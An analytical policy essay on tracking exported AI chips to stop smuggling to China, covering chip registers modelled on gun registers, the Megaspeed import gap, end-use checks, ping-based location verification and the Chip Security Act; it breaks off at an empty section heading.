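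Other proposals would list clusters instead of individual chips. In September 2024 BIS proposed quarterly reports from US organisations that planned to train AI models or acquire a large training cluster, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn (2024). The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns on AI risk, suggested a registry of every large collection of advanced chips in the United States. A list of clusters shows who could train a powerful model, but it won't reveal that 500 chips have left a cluster of 20,000 unless it also identifies the chips in each cluster.

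### The life of an entry

A chip's entry would have to change whenever the chip moves, changes hands or stops working.

| Event | Who reports | What the entry needs | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging | Chip maker and packaging plant | Chip's identity, model and date | Plant writes off good chips as faulty |
| Assembly | Server maker | Which chips are in which server | A swapped module makes two server records wrong |
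| Sale | Seller, with the buyer's confirmation | Buyer, its ultimate parent, delivery address, any export licence | Seller enters a distributor or front company as the final owner |
| Installation | Data-centre operator | Building, rack and date | Operator enters stored chips as installed |
| Resale | Old owner, with the new owner's confirmation | New owner, address and date | Only one side reports |
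| Lease | Owner | Tenant, its ultimate parent, dates | Tenant sublets to someone else |
| Repair | Owner and repairer | Faulty chip, replacement, date of return | Owner keeps both chips under one entry |
| Destruction | Owner and recycler | Chip's identity, proof of destruction | Owner writes off working chips as scrap |

Errors at the packaging plant are the hardest to find later, because an inspector working from the register won't know to look for a chip that was never entered. Suppose a foundry sends a plant enough wafers for 60,000 chips. The plant reports that 10 percent are faulty and registers 54,000. If only 9 percent were really faulty, 600 good chips have left the plant unregistered. The register's keeper could guard against this by comparing fault rates between plants and asking to see the rejects.

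Individual chips become much harder to trace once they are inside servers, as Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* points out. It also reports that smugglers have removed chips from servers after an inspection. The server maker should therefore record every chip inside each machine, preferably using software to read their identifiers. If staff copied the identifiers from labels by hand, some typing mistakes would later look like missing chips.

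A register needs more than the buyer's name, because control of a company can change while its chips stay where they are. Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company in Epoch AI's list of cases, was once a subsidiary of the Chinese gaming company 7Road. According to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. In November 2023 that company sold it to a shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean who is now Megaspeed's chief executive. A register that records only sales of chips would not show that a sale like this had given new people control of every chip the company owns, so companies that own chips should also have to report changes in their own ownership.

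The register would need a separate field for leases, showing who rents each chip. Megaspeed rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, as US rules then allowed. Leaving out such tenants would be a large omission. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

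Repairs are a less obvious way for chips to go missing. If 3 percent of a company's 100,000 chips fail each year, it should return 3,000 faulty chips and receive 3,000 replacements. If the repairer sends replacements before receiving the faulty chips, a dishonest owner could report a working chip as faulty and sell it instead of returning it. The register should keep the old chip under the owner's name until the repairer confirms receiving it.

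An owner could also secretly sell working chips and report them destroyed, much as some Australian dealers recorded working pistols as deactivated. A recycler can prevent this by reading each chip's identifier before crushing it. Shavit's scheme would also allow an investigation whenever an owner reported many chips lost or destroyed beyond recognition.

### Comparing the entries with a count

With these records, an inspector can calculate how many chips a company should have:

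expected stock = opening stock + receipts − recorded transfers − recorded retirements

unexplained gap = expected stock − chips found

Suppose a cloud company starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 4,000, and reports selling 1,500 and scrapping 200. It should have 12,300. If an inspector finds 12,290, somebody probably forgot to record a few repairs. If the inspector finds 11,000, the company has to explain what happened to 1,300 chips.

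Nuclear inspectors do the same calculation for plutonium and call the gap "material unaccounted for". They have to tolerate some error, because plutonium sticks to pipes and scales are not perfectly accurate. Chips can be counted in whole numbers, so the gaps in honest owners' records should be much smaller.

### The Megaspeed gap

Press reports give enough figures to try this on a real company, Megaspeed. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported in December 2025 that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since its founding in 2023, and that Nvidia had catalogued Megaspeed-owned equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs.

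| Item | GPUs |
|---|---|
| Opening stock in 2023 | 0 (assumed) |
| Receipts through November 2025 | at least 136,000 |
| Recorded transfers and retirements | none published |
| Expected stock | at least 136,000 |
| Found | about 86,000 |
| Unexplained gap | about 50,000 |

The gap is about 37 percent of the imports, which is far too large for clerical mistakes alone, but it doesn't prove smuggling. Epoch AI includes the 50,000 GPUs in its total of diverted or missing chips, though its model allows for the possibility that none were diverted to China.

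Megaspeed denied any illegal transfers and said it complied with US export controls. In November 2026 it said it had hired a US law firm to make a full inventory of its GPUs and had cooperated with BIS inspections (Cheong 2026, *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*). Nvidia said in mid-November 2025 that the GPUs were "where they are supposed to be", and a month later that it had identified "substantially" all of the products. If Nvidia's second statement was right, most of the gap had an innocent explanation.

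An investigator would have several such explanations to rule out:

- The chips were in storage. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when a US permit system for Southeast Asia was due to start. It may have bought more than its data centres could hold. Nvidia inspected separate warehouses but wouldn't say whether their contents matched the missing number.
- The count came before the last deliveries. Another batch of Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell line, arrived in November 2025.
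- Customs counted some chips twice. The import figure combines Malaysian and Indonesian records, so a server that entered Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia could appear in both.
- The two totals used different units. Each Blackwell GPU contains two large pieces of silicon, and a list that counted the pieces would double the number.
- The chips were elsewhere or belonged to someone else. Nvidia may not have visited every site, and Megaspeed may have returned some chips, sold them lawfully or imported them for another company.

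The missing hardware could plausibly be in storage for a few months, but storing it longer would be expensive. Epoch AI values it at about $1.7 billion. If it loses its value evenly over four years, leaving it unused for six months would cost more than $200 million.

The published figures also aren't quite consistent. *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a summary of Bloomberg's investigation, reports that more than half of the imports were Blackwell chips but that Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand of those in the data centres. Fewer than 68,000 of the 136,000 known imports were therefore older chips, too few to account for the rest of the 86,000 that Nvidia catalogued. Perhaps the catalogue included Blackwells in warehouses, or the customs records missed some older chips. A register's operators should compare imports with catalogued chips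 separately for each model, since totals can hide this kind of contradiction.

Investigators had to assemble such figures from several places. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed. That June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials visited the company. But customs records list the later batch of Blackwells five months after Nvidia's decision. Another supplier may have sold them, or they may have come from an earlier order. A register of sales would show which.

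A register would also have allowed a quick check. If 50,000 of 136,000 listed chips are missing, an inspector who asks to see ten chosen at random from the register has about a 99 percent chance (1 − (86/136)^10) of asking for at least one missing chip. Choosing ten from the servers in the building would not reveal any missing chips, because only chips that are present can be chosen.

The case was still unresolved in early December 2026. Commerce had added Megaspeed and six other companies to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. It did not state in the rule that any diversion had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). Singapore's prime minister said that police had released Alice Huang, the former chief executive, because there was no basis for prosecution, but that the investigation of the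 company continued (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026).

There is also some evidence of chips in China. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found restricted Nvidia chips in a Chinese data centre linked to Huang and traced one rack to the server maker Gigabyte. That doesn't establish that the rack had belonged to Megaspeed, and a rack of that type holds only 72 GPUs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since admitted to Congress that some Nvidia chips ended up in China, but says Nvidia didn't know, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026).

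### Which chips and owners to cover

Gun registers cost more and meet more resistance when they cover millions of ordinary owners. A chip register can mostly avoid this by excluding consumer hardware, but a performance threshold alone won't exclude it. US export rules have used a threshold of 4,800 for total processing performance. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, scores about 5,300, so a register with the same threshold would cover many gamers' computers. Nvidia also made a slightly slower version of the card for China that scored just under 4,800, and chip makers could avoid a register in the same way. Limiting the register to chips designed for data centres would exclude gamers, but it would miss the gaming cards that Chinese workshops refit for AI.

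The threshold could instead depend on how many chips someone buys. According to an analysis from Fudan University, BIS reportedly considered a licensing rule in early 2026 based on how much computing power a company wanted to acquire, but withdrew it before publication. Shavit's scheme would similarly exempt individuals who held only a small fraction of all chips.

Such exemptions encourage smugglers to split their orders. Fifty buyers with 20 chips each would together hold 1,000, but none would reach a threshold of 100. Restricted chips do reach Chinese users in small lots. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 of them, worth $1.7 million, as part of much larger contracts between July 2025 and January 2026. A reasonable compromise would make sellers report every data-centre chip but require regular counts only from larger owners.

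Leaving out chips sold before the register opened would matter less than leaving out older guns does. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year, a register of new chips would cover half of that power after one year and seven-eighths after three, even if nobody retired an old chip. At the 2023 rate of production and imports, a register of new American guns would cover only about 8 percent of civilian guns after three years.

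If the register does include older chips, it shouldn't rely on what owners declare. If a register had opened in December 2025 and Megaspeed had declared 86,000 GPUs, that figure would have matched what Nvidia found, and the register wouldn't have shown the gap. New Zealand's gun register has the same weakness. But chip makers and server makers have recent sales records, so the register's keeper could compare each owner's declaration with what its suppliers shipped.

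Enrolment could begin with new chips from Nvidia, AMD and the main server makers. The largest cloud companies could add their existing stock next, since they already keep inventories, and smaller owners could follow once the system worked. Canada's gun register shows that enrolling existing items before the system works can be expensive.

The register also needs to define what counts as one entry. Nvidia's largest current systems put 72 GPUs in one rack, so listing racks instead of chips would reduce 136,000 entries to about 1,900. But a rack can stay in place while someone removes the chips. The register could list each chip under its rack, so that one report updates all 72 entries when the whole rack moves and a repairer can still update a single entry.

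The register would need funding, and Convergence Analysis described BIS as severely underfunded. A president could order BIS to create the register but would usually need Congress to provide more money. A fee on each new chip would be easy to collect because there are so few makers. If the register cost $50 million a year and makers sold five million chips, the fee would be $10 on a product that costs tens of thousands of dollars. Makers would need to register each chip before selling it, so they couldn't avoid the fee by not registering, as reluctant gun owners in Canada could.

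### Getting reports from other countries

Many of the owners BIS would most like to cover are in Malaysia, Singapore and other countries where it has no police powers. As with traces, BIS would depend on local governments and on companies that want to keep buying American chips.

In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said that the United States had asked his country to monitor every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips, to make sure that servers reached their declared destination and did not "suddenly move to another ship" (Fortune, 2025). In November 2026 Malaysia was still investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary had re-exported hardware it imported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Import records alone couldn't answer that, because they don't show whether hardware later left the country.

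The US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 will produce some of the missing records. According to Morrison Foerster, its licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries also covers transfers within them, and suppliers must report transactions with the American-owned companies it exempts. BIS should therefore learn about many new receipts and transfers, but it would still need opening stocks, retirements and physical counts to calculate any gap between recorded and actual holdings.

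### If smugglers refuse to report

Honest companies that deal with a smuggler will report their side of each transaction. These reports can be enough to show that chips are unaccounted for, even though the smuggler won't report sending 2,000 of them to Shenzhen.

Suppose a shell company in Kuala Lumpur buys 2,000 chips from an honest server maker. The server maker reports the sale, so the register lists the shell company as the owner. If the shell company passes the chips on without reporting it, it won't be able to show them to an inspector. If it claims to have sold them to a real cloud company, that company will deny it. If it invents a buyer, that buyer will have to confirm the purchase and show the chips. The register relies on the server maker to report the sale, much as American machine-gun law relies on makers and sellers to register the guns.

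Landlords, repairers and shipping companies can supply further evidence. A data-centre operator can report that the chips never arrived, and a repairer can report that someone other than the listed owner sent in a chip. Lawful buyers of second-hand chips could check the register before paying, which would make diverted chips harder to sell outside China. Employees may also know what their company left out. *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reports that researchers wanted BIS to have a whistleblower programme and to be notified of chip exports.

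A register works only if someone checks the chips before a shell company that bought them disappears. Hao Global's smuggling lasted about eight months, so an annual count of chips could have come too late. An inspector should visit new buyers within weeks of delivery, and sellers could hold back the next shipment until the first count is complete.

Honest reports are also less useful when a seller's staff help the smuggler. If inspectors had accepted the replicas alleged in the Supermicro case as the registered servers, the calculation would have shown no gap.

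## Verifying where exported items are

A register can list a chip in Malaysia while the chip is running in Shenzhen, so someone has to check where exported items really are. The US government has long made such checks on exported guns. Since 2020, many of those guns have been the responsibility of BIS, the agency that also checks on AI chips.

### How officials check exported guns

Suppose an American company applies for a licence to sell 500 pistols to a distributor in Guatemala. Before deciding, officials can carry out an end-use check by sending someone to confirm that the distributor exists and ordered the guns. After delivery, they can do another by visiting again and comparing the distributor's stock and sales records with the licence.

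GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), an audit of gun exports written for Congress, describes three possible results of a check. The result is "favorable" if the company seems to be a reliable recipient of American goods, "unfavorable" if the facts don't match the licence or the rules, and "unverified" if officials couldn't establish whether the company is legitimate. After an unfavourable result, officials can refuse or revoke licences, add the company to a watch list or refer the case to investigators.

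Officials can check any company in the transaction, but they learn mainly about that company's part in it. A visit to a freight forwarder may show that it hands goods on properly without showing where they ended up. A gun distributor is supposed to sell its stock, so an inspector who finds the pistols gone has to rely on its sales records to learn where they went. Chips sold to a data centre are easier to account for, because they should still be there.

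### How often the checks find trouble

The State Department's Blue Lantern programme has run end-use checks on defence goods, including guns, since 1990. In fiscal 2022 officials began 305 checks in more than 60 countries and closed 226, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern End Use Monitoring Report*. Sixty-seven of the closed checks, or 30 percent, were unfavourable.

In fiscal 2019, more than 40 percent of closed end-use checks on defense exports revealed inconsistencies or details that officials couldn't verify, according to *Defense Export End Use Checks Continue to Find Problems*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The firm's later reports put the unfavourable share at over a third for 2024 (*Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*) and under a third for 2025 (*Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*). The 2025 title may slightly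 overstate the improvement, because with only a couple of hundred cases a year, the share could move by several percentage points by chance.

These failure rates of about a third should be well above the average for all American arms exports, because officials choose transactions that already look suspicious. A result can also be unfavourable only because a foreign company didn't answer or its details differed from the application, rather than because the buyer diverted the arms. FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, described an earlier period in which officials made 400 to 600 checks a year and roughly 50 to 100 were unfavourable. The higher failure rate since then could reflect more diversion, but it could equally reflect fewer, better-chosen checks.

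The published rates show that officials often find something wrong, but not whether their visits reduce diversion. A better test of the programme would compare diversion among similar buyers that officials did and didn't visit. If officials picked some of their visits at random, they could also estimate how common problems are among all buyers.

### When gun exports moved to BIS

Until March 2020 the State Department licensed most American gun exports. The government then moved licensing of non-automatic and semi-automatic guns up to .50 calibre to BIS, part of the Commerce Department, and left fully automatic guns with State. This made exporting simpler, because Commerce didn't require exporters to register or pay licence fees and let one licence cover several end users.

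GAO compared exports in the three fiscal years before the change with those in 2021 to 2023, adjusting for inflation. The total rose by 7 percent, from $960 million to $1.03 billion. Sales to resellers rose by 20 percent, and sales to 36 countries that officials later classed as high-risk rose by 60 percent, from $63 million to $101 million. Pakistan, Guatemala and Panama accounted for most of the increase in sales to high-risk countries. More exports to these countries means more chances for diversion, but GAO measured legal sales, and a few large orders can greatly change the figures for small countries.

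In 2023 an assassin killed an Ecuadorian presidential candidate with an American gun that had been legally exported to Peru. The US Commerce Department also found that resellers in third countries had diverted guns to Russia. That October it stopped issuing most new export licences for sales to non-government buyers while it reviewed its policy.

The stricter rules followed in May 2024. For non-government buyers in the 36 high-risk countries, Commerce would refuse a licence unless the exporter showed that the particular sale posed no substantial risk. It revoked these buyers' existing licences from July and cut the usual life of a new licence from four years to one. Exporters also had to supply the importing country's permit, where that country required one, and for some destinations a purchase order.

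In September 2025, the Trump administration's Commerce Department rescinded most of these changes, including the presumption against sales to the 36 countries. The strict policy had lasted only about sixteen months, and guns often take years to turn up at crime scenes, so researchers will struggle to tell whether the policy reduced diversion.

The same small group of BIS export control officers checks guns and semiconductors. These officers are law-enforcement staff, each assigned to a region, and as of October 2024 BIS had 11 posts for them abroad. Twenty-six of the 36 high-risk countries for guns were outside any officer's region. Malaysia and Indonesia were among the 36, and both are now on BIS's list of countries where chips are especially likely to be diverted.

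BIS can send agents from the United States to countries where it has no officer, usually between May and September and for about two weeks at a time. These agents are experienced in investigation but may not know the country. BIS can also ask diplomats or Commerce's trade-promotion staff to make the checks. They have local knowledge, but most have never worked on a criminal investigation. GAO worried that trade-promotion staff could have a conflict of interest, because they might introduce an American exporter to a distributor and later have to inspect that distributor. From 2021 to 2023, BIS's overseas officers made about 55 percent of its checks on guns and related items, visiting agents made 38 percent, and diplomatic staff made the rest.

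### Ways to check on a chip

A gun can't report its position, so no firearm study measures whether remote location checks reduce diversion. The evidence for chips comes from physics, small demonstrations and cost models.

In March 2024, the head of export enforcement at BIS called such checks "interesting" ideas, and another official said that BIS wasn't mandating tracking, according to Export Compliance Daily's *No Plans to Mandate Location, Tech Monitoring of Chip Exports* (2024). Interest has grown since then as more smuggling cases have become public.

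Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the main options in a 2026 report. Feldgoise explained the results to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* A good method has to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, which roughly means that an outsider can confirm the result, the result is precise enough to be useful and hard to fake, and inspectors can repeat the check later. CSET judged that only physical inspections and ping-based location verification, which times a chip's reply to a signal, currently meet all four criteria.

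| Method | How it works | Main weakness | Meets all four criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits and identifies the chips | Slow and expensive | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends hardware to an inspector | Doesn't show where the hardware was before | No |
| Video inspection | The owner films the chips on request | The owner can stage or fake the film | No |
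| Inventory software | A program reports which chips the owner has | The owner may control what it reports | No |
| Satellite positioning (GPS) | A receiver calculates its position | Weak signals indoors, and easy to fake | No |
| Network mapping | An observer infers the place from the chip's network connections | Traffic can take a misleading route | No |
| Ping-based verification | A trusted server times the chip's signed reply | Works only when the chip is online | Yes |

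According to CSET, every method that fails falls short on security, and some also fall short on accuracy or verifiability. With video, for example, Avellar (2026) warns in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that an owner could stage a walkthrough or generate the footage with AI. An inspector can make this harder by directing the camera and asking the owner to open a particular server, but still sees only what the camera sends.

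A physical inspection meets the criteria only if the inspector tests the chips themselves, since a smuggler can copy labels, as the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly did. Short notice also helps, because a company with weeks to prepare may be able to borrow the right hardware.

### How a timed signal limits distance

Ping-based verification relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. The verifier sets up "landmark" servers at known places, and one of them checks a chip in the following steps:

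1. The server sends the chip a new random message and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the message and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the timer when the reply arrives.
4. It checks the signature to confirm which chip's key produced it.
5. It calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time.

The signal has to go out and come back, so:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

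Suppose a server in Singapore checks a chip that should be in a data centre in Johor, just across the Malaysian border, and the reply arrives 10 milliseconds later. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 2,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds. The signal has to go there and back, so the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. The chip is therefore outside mainland China, assuming nobody has extracted its key.

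A cautious verifier might use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres per second, because radio links can be faster than fibre. The limit would then be 1,500 kilometres, which still rules out Hainan.

The chip could be in Sumatra or southern Thailand rather than Johor, and the reply doesn't show who is using it. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), acknowledges that timing is much less precise than GPS but considers it precise enough for export controls and much harder to fake. BIS mostly needs to know whether a chip is in a forbidden country.

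A slow reply proves much less about a chip's location than a fast one. If the reply takes 60 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 6,000 kilometres of Singapore, a range that includes both Johor and Beijing. It might be in China, or it might be in Johor behind a congested network or a busy server. Treating every chip that replies slowly as smuggled would therefore produce many false accusations.

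The verifier can try many times and use the fastest reply, which gives the tightest limit on how far away the chip could be, because ordinary delays only make replies slower. If each attempt had a 5 percent chance of producing a fast enough reply, 100 independent attempts would produce at least one about 99 percent of the time. A chip that is consistently slow while others in the same building reply quickly would be worth inspecting in person.

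A smuggler gains nothing by putting a relay in Johor and forwarding the message to a chip in China, because the extra journey adds delay. The serious attacks target the checking equipment or the chip's key, and the fingerprints proposed by Tee and Happel are meant to avoid the key's weakness. If the verifier subtracts an expected signing time to get a tighter limit on the chip's distance, a device that signs faster than expected could also seem closer than it is. Counting the whole delay as travel time avoids this but loosens the limit.

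The number of servers needed depends a good deal on geography. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there could rule out a chip being in China only if the chip's reply took less than about 1.4 milliseconds. A data centre in northern Vietnam would therefore need a server very close by, whereas one server in Singapore could cover much of Malaysia. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an IAPS estimate that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers, at roughly $25,000 a year each. That would total $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A demonstration with Nvidia H100s used existing Google cloud servers, which suggests that not all the servers in a real system might have to be new.

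### Silent chips and chips in transit

A chip can't respond to a ping while it is in a crate, a warehouse, a broken server or a data centre that keeps its machines off the internet. Avellar notes that timing checks therefore reveal little during shipping and storage. This is a large gap, because a smuggler can divert chips before anyone installs them.

Suppose a chip maker has sold 100,000 chips abroad and 2 percent are offline for ordinary reasons at any moment. If a smuggler diverts 500 others and keeps them offline, 2,500 chips are offline, and the verifier can't tell from that alone which ones were diverted. The verifier could give each owner a month to bring the chips online or explain why they are offline, then send an inspector to the owners with the most unexplained chips.

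Such a rule would probably have helped in the Megaspeed case. Ping checks would have flagged any GPUs in storage as unresponsive, and inspectors could then have asked to see them in the warehouse. This requires a register, because a verifier can't notice that a chip has failed to respond if nobody has listed it.

*US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) relays a Reuters report that American authorities hid tracking devices in selected shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers, in the packaging and sometimes in the servers themselves. A hidden tracker can reveal a smuggling route before the chips reach a data centre. Trackers work best in a few suspicious shipments, because smugglers who expect them in every crate will look for them.

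### What the checks would cost

CSET also estimated how many diverted chips physical inspections and pings would detect per dollar. It modelled each method's cost and expected detections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections did not detect more chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

Pings did well because checking another chip costs very little once the software and servers exist, while another inspection means another trip. If a ping system costs $12.5 million a year, the top of the IAPS range for servers, and an inspection costs $25,000, the same budget would pay for 500 inspections. If the ping system found 10,000 diverted chips, each inspection would have to find 20 on average to match it. Some visits might find hundreds, but most would probably find none.

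All ten million scenarios come from one model. If the model is wrong about how easily smugglers can evade pings, running more scenarios won't fix the error. The researchers concede that pings have "serious limitations". They also say that nobody can know how much smuggling the checks would deter, and that estimates of existing smuggling are very uncertain.

The last of these weaknesses matters more for deciding how much to spend than for choosing between pings and inspections. If the true number of diverted chips were twice as high, both methods would probably find about twice as many, and pings would still find more per dollar. Evasion matters more to the choice, because a new way to fool pings could make them useless without affecting inspections. That is a good reason to keep some inspectors even if they find fewer chips per dollar. CSET's *Export Controls* concludes that the best system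 would probably combine pings with a small number of physical inspections.

A missing reply gives BIS a lead but doesn't recover a diverted chip, so the benefit depends on what investigators do with the lead.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of location check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of a House version. In July 2026 the managers of the Senate's annual defence bill planned to include the act along with two other chip measures, according to *Tech* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing objected to the plan.

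On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the committee's chip measures to the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed for a package of three chip bills. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act has a good chance of becoming law if it stays in the package. It was not yet law on 5 December, and negotiators could still change the text.

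A version from June 2026 shows how the law might work. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed that the Commerce Department study the options, report to Congress within 210 days and issue a final rule within a year. After that, exported data-centre AI chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. Commerce could accept any of four kinds:

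- regular on-site audits or inventories
- regular statements from an American company, or another that Commerce trusts, confirming that it can account for all its chips
- ping-based verification
- any other method that Commerce believes can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip to a forbidden country

The law would let Commerce set different requirements for different regions and companies. Commerce could also record each exported chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply that information. This record would amount to the kind of register described in the previous section, but only for exported chips.

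Under the second option, an American company would have to keep secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. That suits Microsoft running its own data centre in Malaysia, but not a server maker that sells its machines to a foreign customer and then has to rely on the customer to report where they are.

The amendment also does not direct Commerce to require a feature that stops chips working outside an approved area, a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. It exempts chips in the United States, so a company like Hao Global could receive chips there without any location check. If the chip maker put the same software in every chip, it might still notice a few of them replying from abroad, but smugglers would have good reason to disable the software or keep the chips offline.

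### Arguments over the Act

Supporters of the Act argue that better checks would let the United States sell more chips safely. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, says that without better checks BIS must choose between broad restrictions that push customers towards Chinese chips and looser ones that allow more smuggling. Dorsey (2026) makes a conservative case for the bill in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, arguing that the United States doesn't know where its most important chips go. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Foundation for American Innovation concedes that software checks are easier to fool than hardware checks. It still expects software checks to deter large smuggling projects, which would have to fake the location of thousands of chips.

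In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's questions.

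Foster is a sponsor of the bill, so his account isn't neutral, but other evidence supports it. Nvidia's recent chips already have signing keys, and IAPS researchers estimated that the necessary software update might cost less than a million dollars and take as little as six months. An older objection, that redesigning a chip takes two or three years, is much weaker now that the bill doesn't direct Commerce to require hardware changes.

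Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale, and that location reveals little because a GPU in Singapore could serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The second point is correct, and rules on renting chips must address it. But BIS would still gain a lot from knowing that a chip sold to Singapore is still there, and occasional pings could show this without tracking every chip in real time.

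Chip companies also fear losing foreign customers, who may not trust hardware that American officials can locate. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urges Congress to pass the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), without measures that could harm the AI chip industry. The June text partly addresses this concern by letting Commerce waive the requirements if they burden American competitiveness too heavily and certain other conditions are met. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

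Any new software in a chip can contain flaws, so location checks also raise security concerns. The June text would have Commerce study whether later improvements to the checks might introduce new vulnerabilities, and it doesn't direct Commerce to require anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's security. According to CAIS Action Fund's reply to critics, companies would hold the location data and alert the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

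Some critics think the Act is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's March 2026 text provides for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the complaint is sensible given what happened with the alleged replicas. Commerce could add this requirement in the final rule without waiting for Congress.

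Rehman also objects to the deadlines. The original bill would have required mechanisms within 180 days, while the newer version allows a year. If smuggling continued at the rate of Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025, another 480,000 H100-equivalents would reach China before the one-year deadline. The new export rule for Southeast Asia may reduce that number, but a shorter deadline for pings and a longer one for harder methods would still make sense.

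### Nvidia's own requirement

Nvidia has started to require a location tool without waiting for a law to mandate one. On 30 November 2026 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, often called "neoclouds", would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia described the software as a way to verify the location and identity of customers' products for export compliance. The tool is free and already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

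Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, mainly to help customers monitor the performance of chips across several data centres. It told Reuters then that the data could show which country the chips were in, but wouldn't say whether this could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Less than a year later, Nvidia was presenting the tool as part of its answer to smuggling, shortly before its chief executive was due to testify to Congress about chips reaching China.

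The tool can also use cryptography to check the integrity of GPUs, which should make it harder to fool than an ordinary inventory list. Its value against smuggling depends on how it gets each chip's location. If the location comes from the customer's own network settings, a dishonest customer may be able to change it. If Nvidia instead times a signed reply from each chip, the customer would have to get around the timing check or the signing key. CSET's low rating for inventory software applies much more to the first design than to the second.

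Nvidia's requirement targets foreign cloud companies, the route that CNAS considered harder to detect. But it doesn't cover a shell company that buys from a reseller and never claims to run a cloud. The software also wouldn't reveal where chips are before their owner installs them. Nvidia says it will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery, and it could send inspectors first to customers that received far more chips than are reporting in.

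Honest customers will have some extra work. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia hardware in Malaysia. He told Martin he worried about new American rules "vilifying an entire region" but would gladly use Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval. BIS could encourage its use by approving licences faster for buyers whose chips reply reliably.

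Nvidia could also produce some of the first real evidence on whether location software reduces diversion by introducing the requirement in some countries a few months before others. Researchers could then compare how many delivered chips went missing in each group. They would need inspections in both groups, because the software can't count missing chips in countries that don't yet use it.

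## Who may keep, search and see the records

Registers, traces and location checks produce records that somebody could later use for another purpose. A list that helps police find a trafficker could also help a government find everyone who owns a rifle it has just banned. A record of where a company keeps its chips could interest its competitors. To address this risk, American gun law restricts who may collect sales records, how officials may search them, and who may see the results.

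### Limits on American gun records

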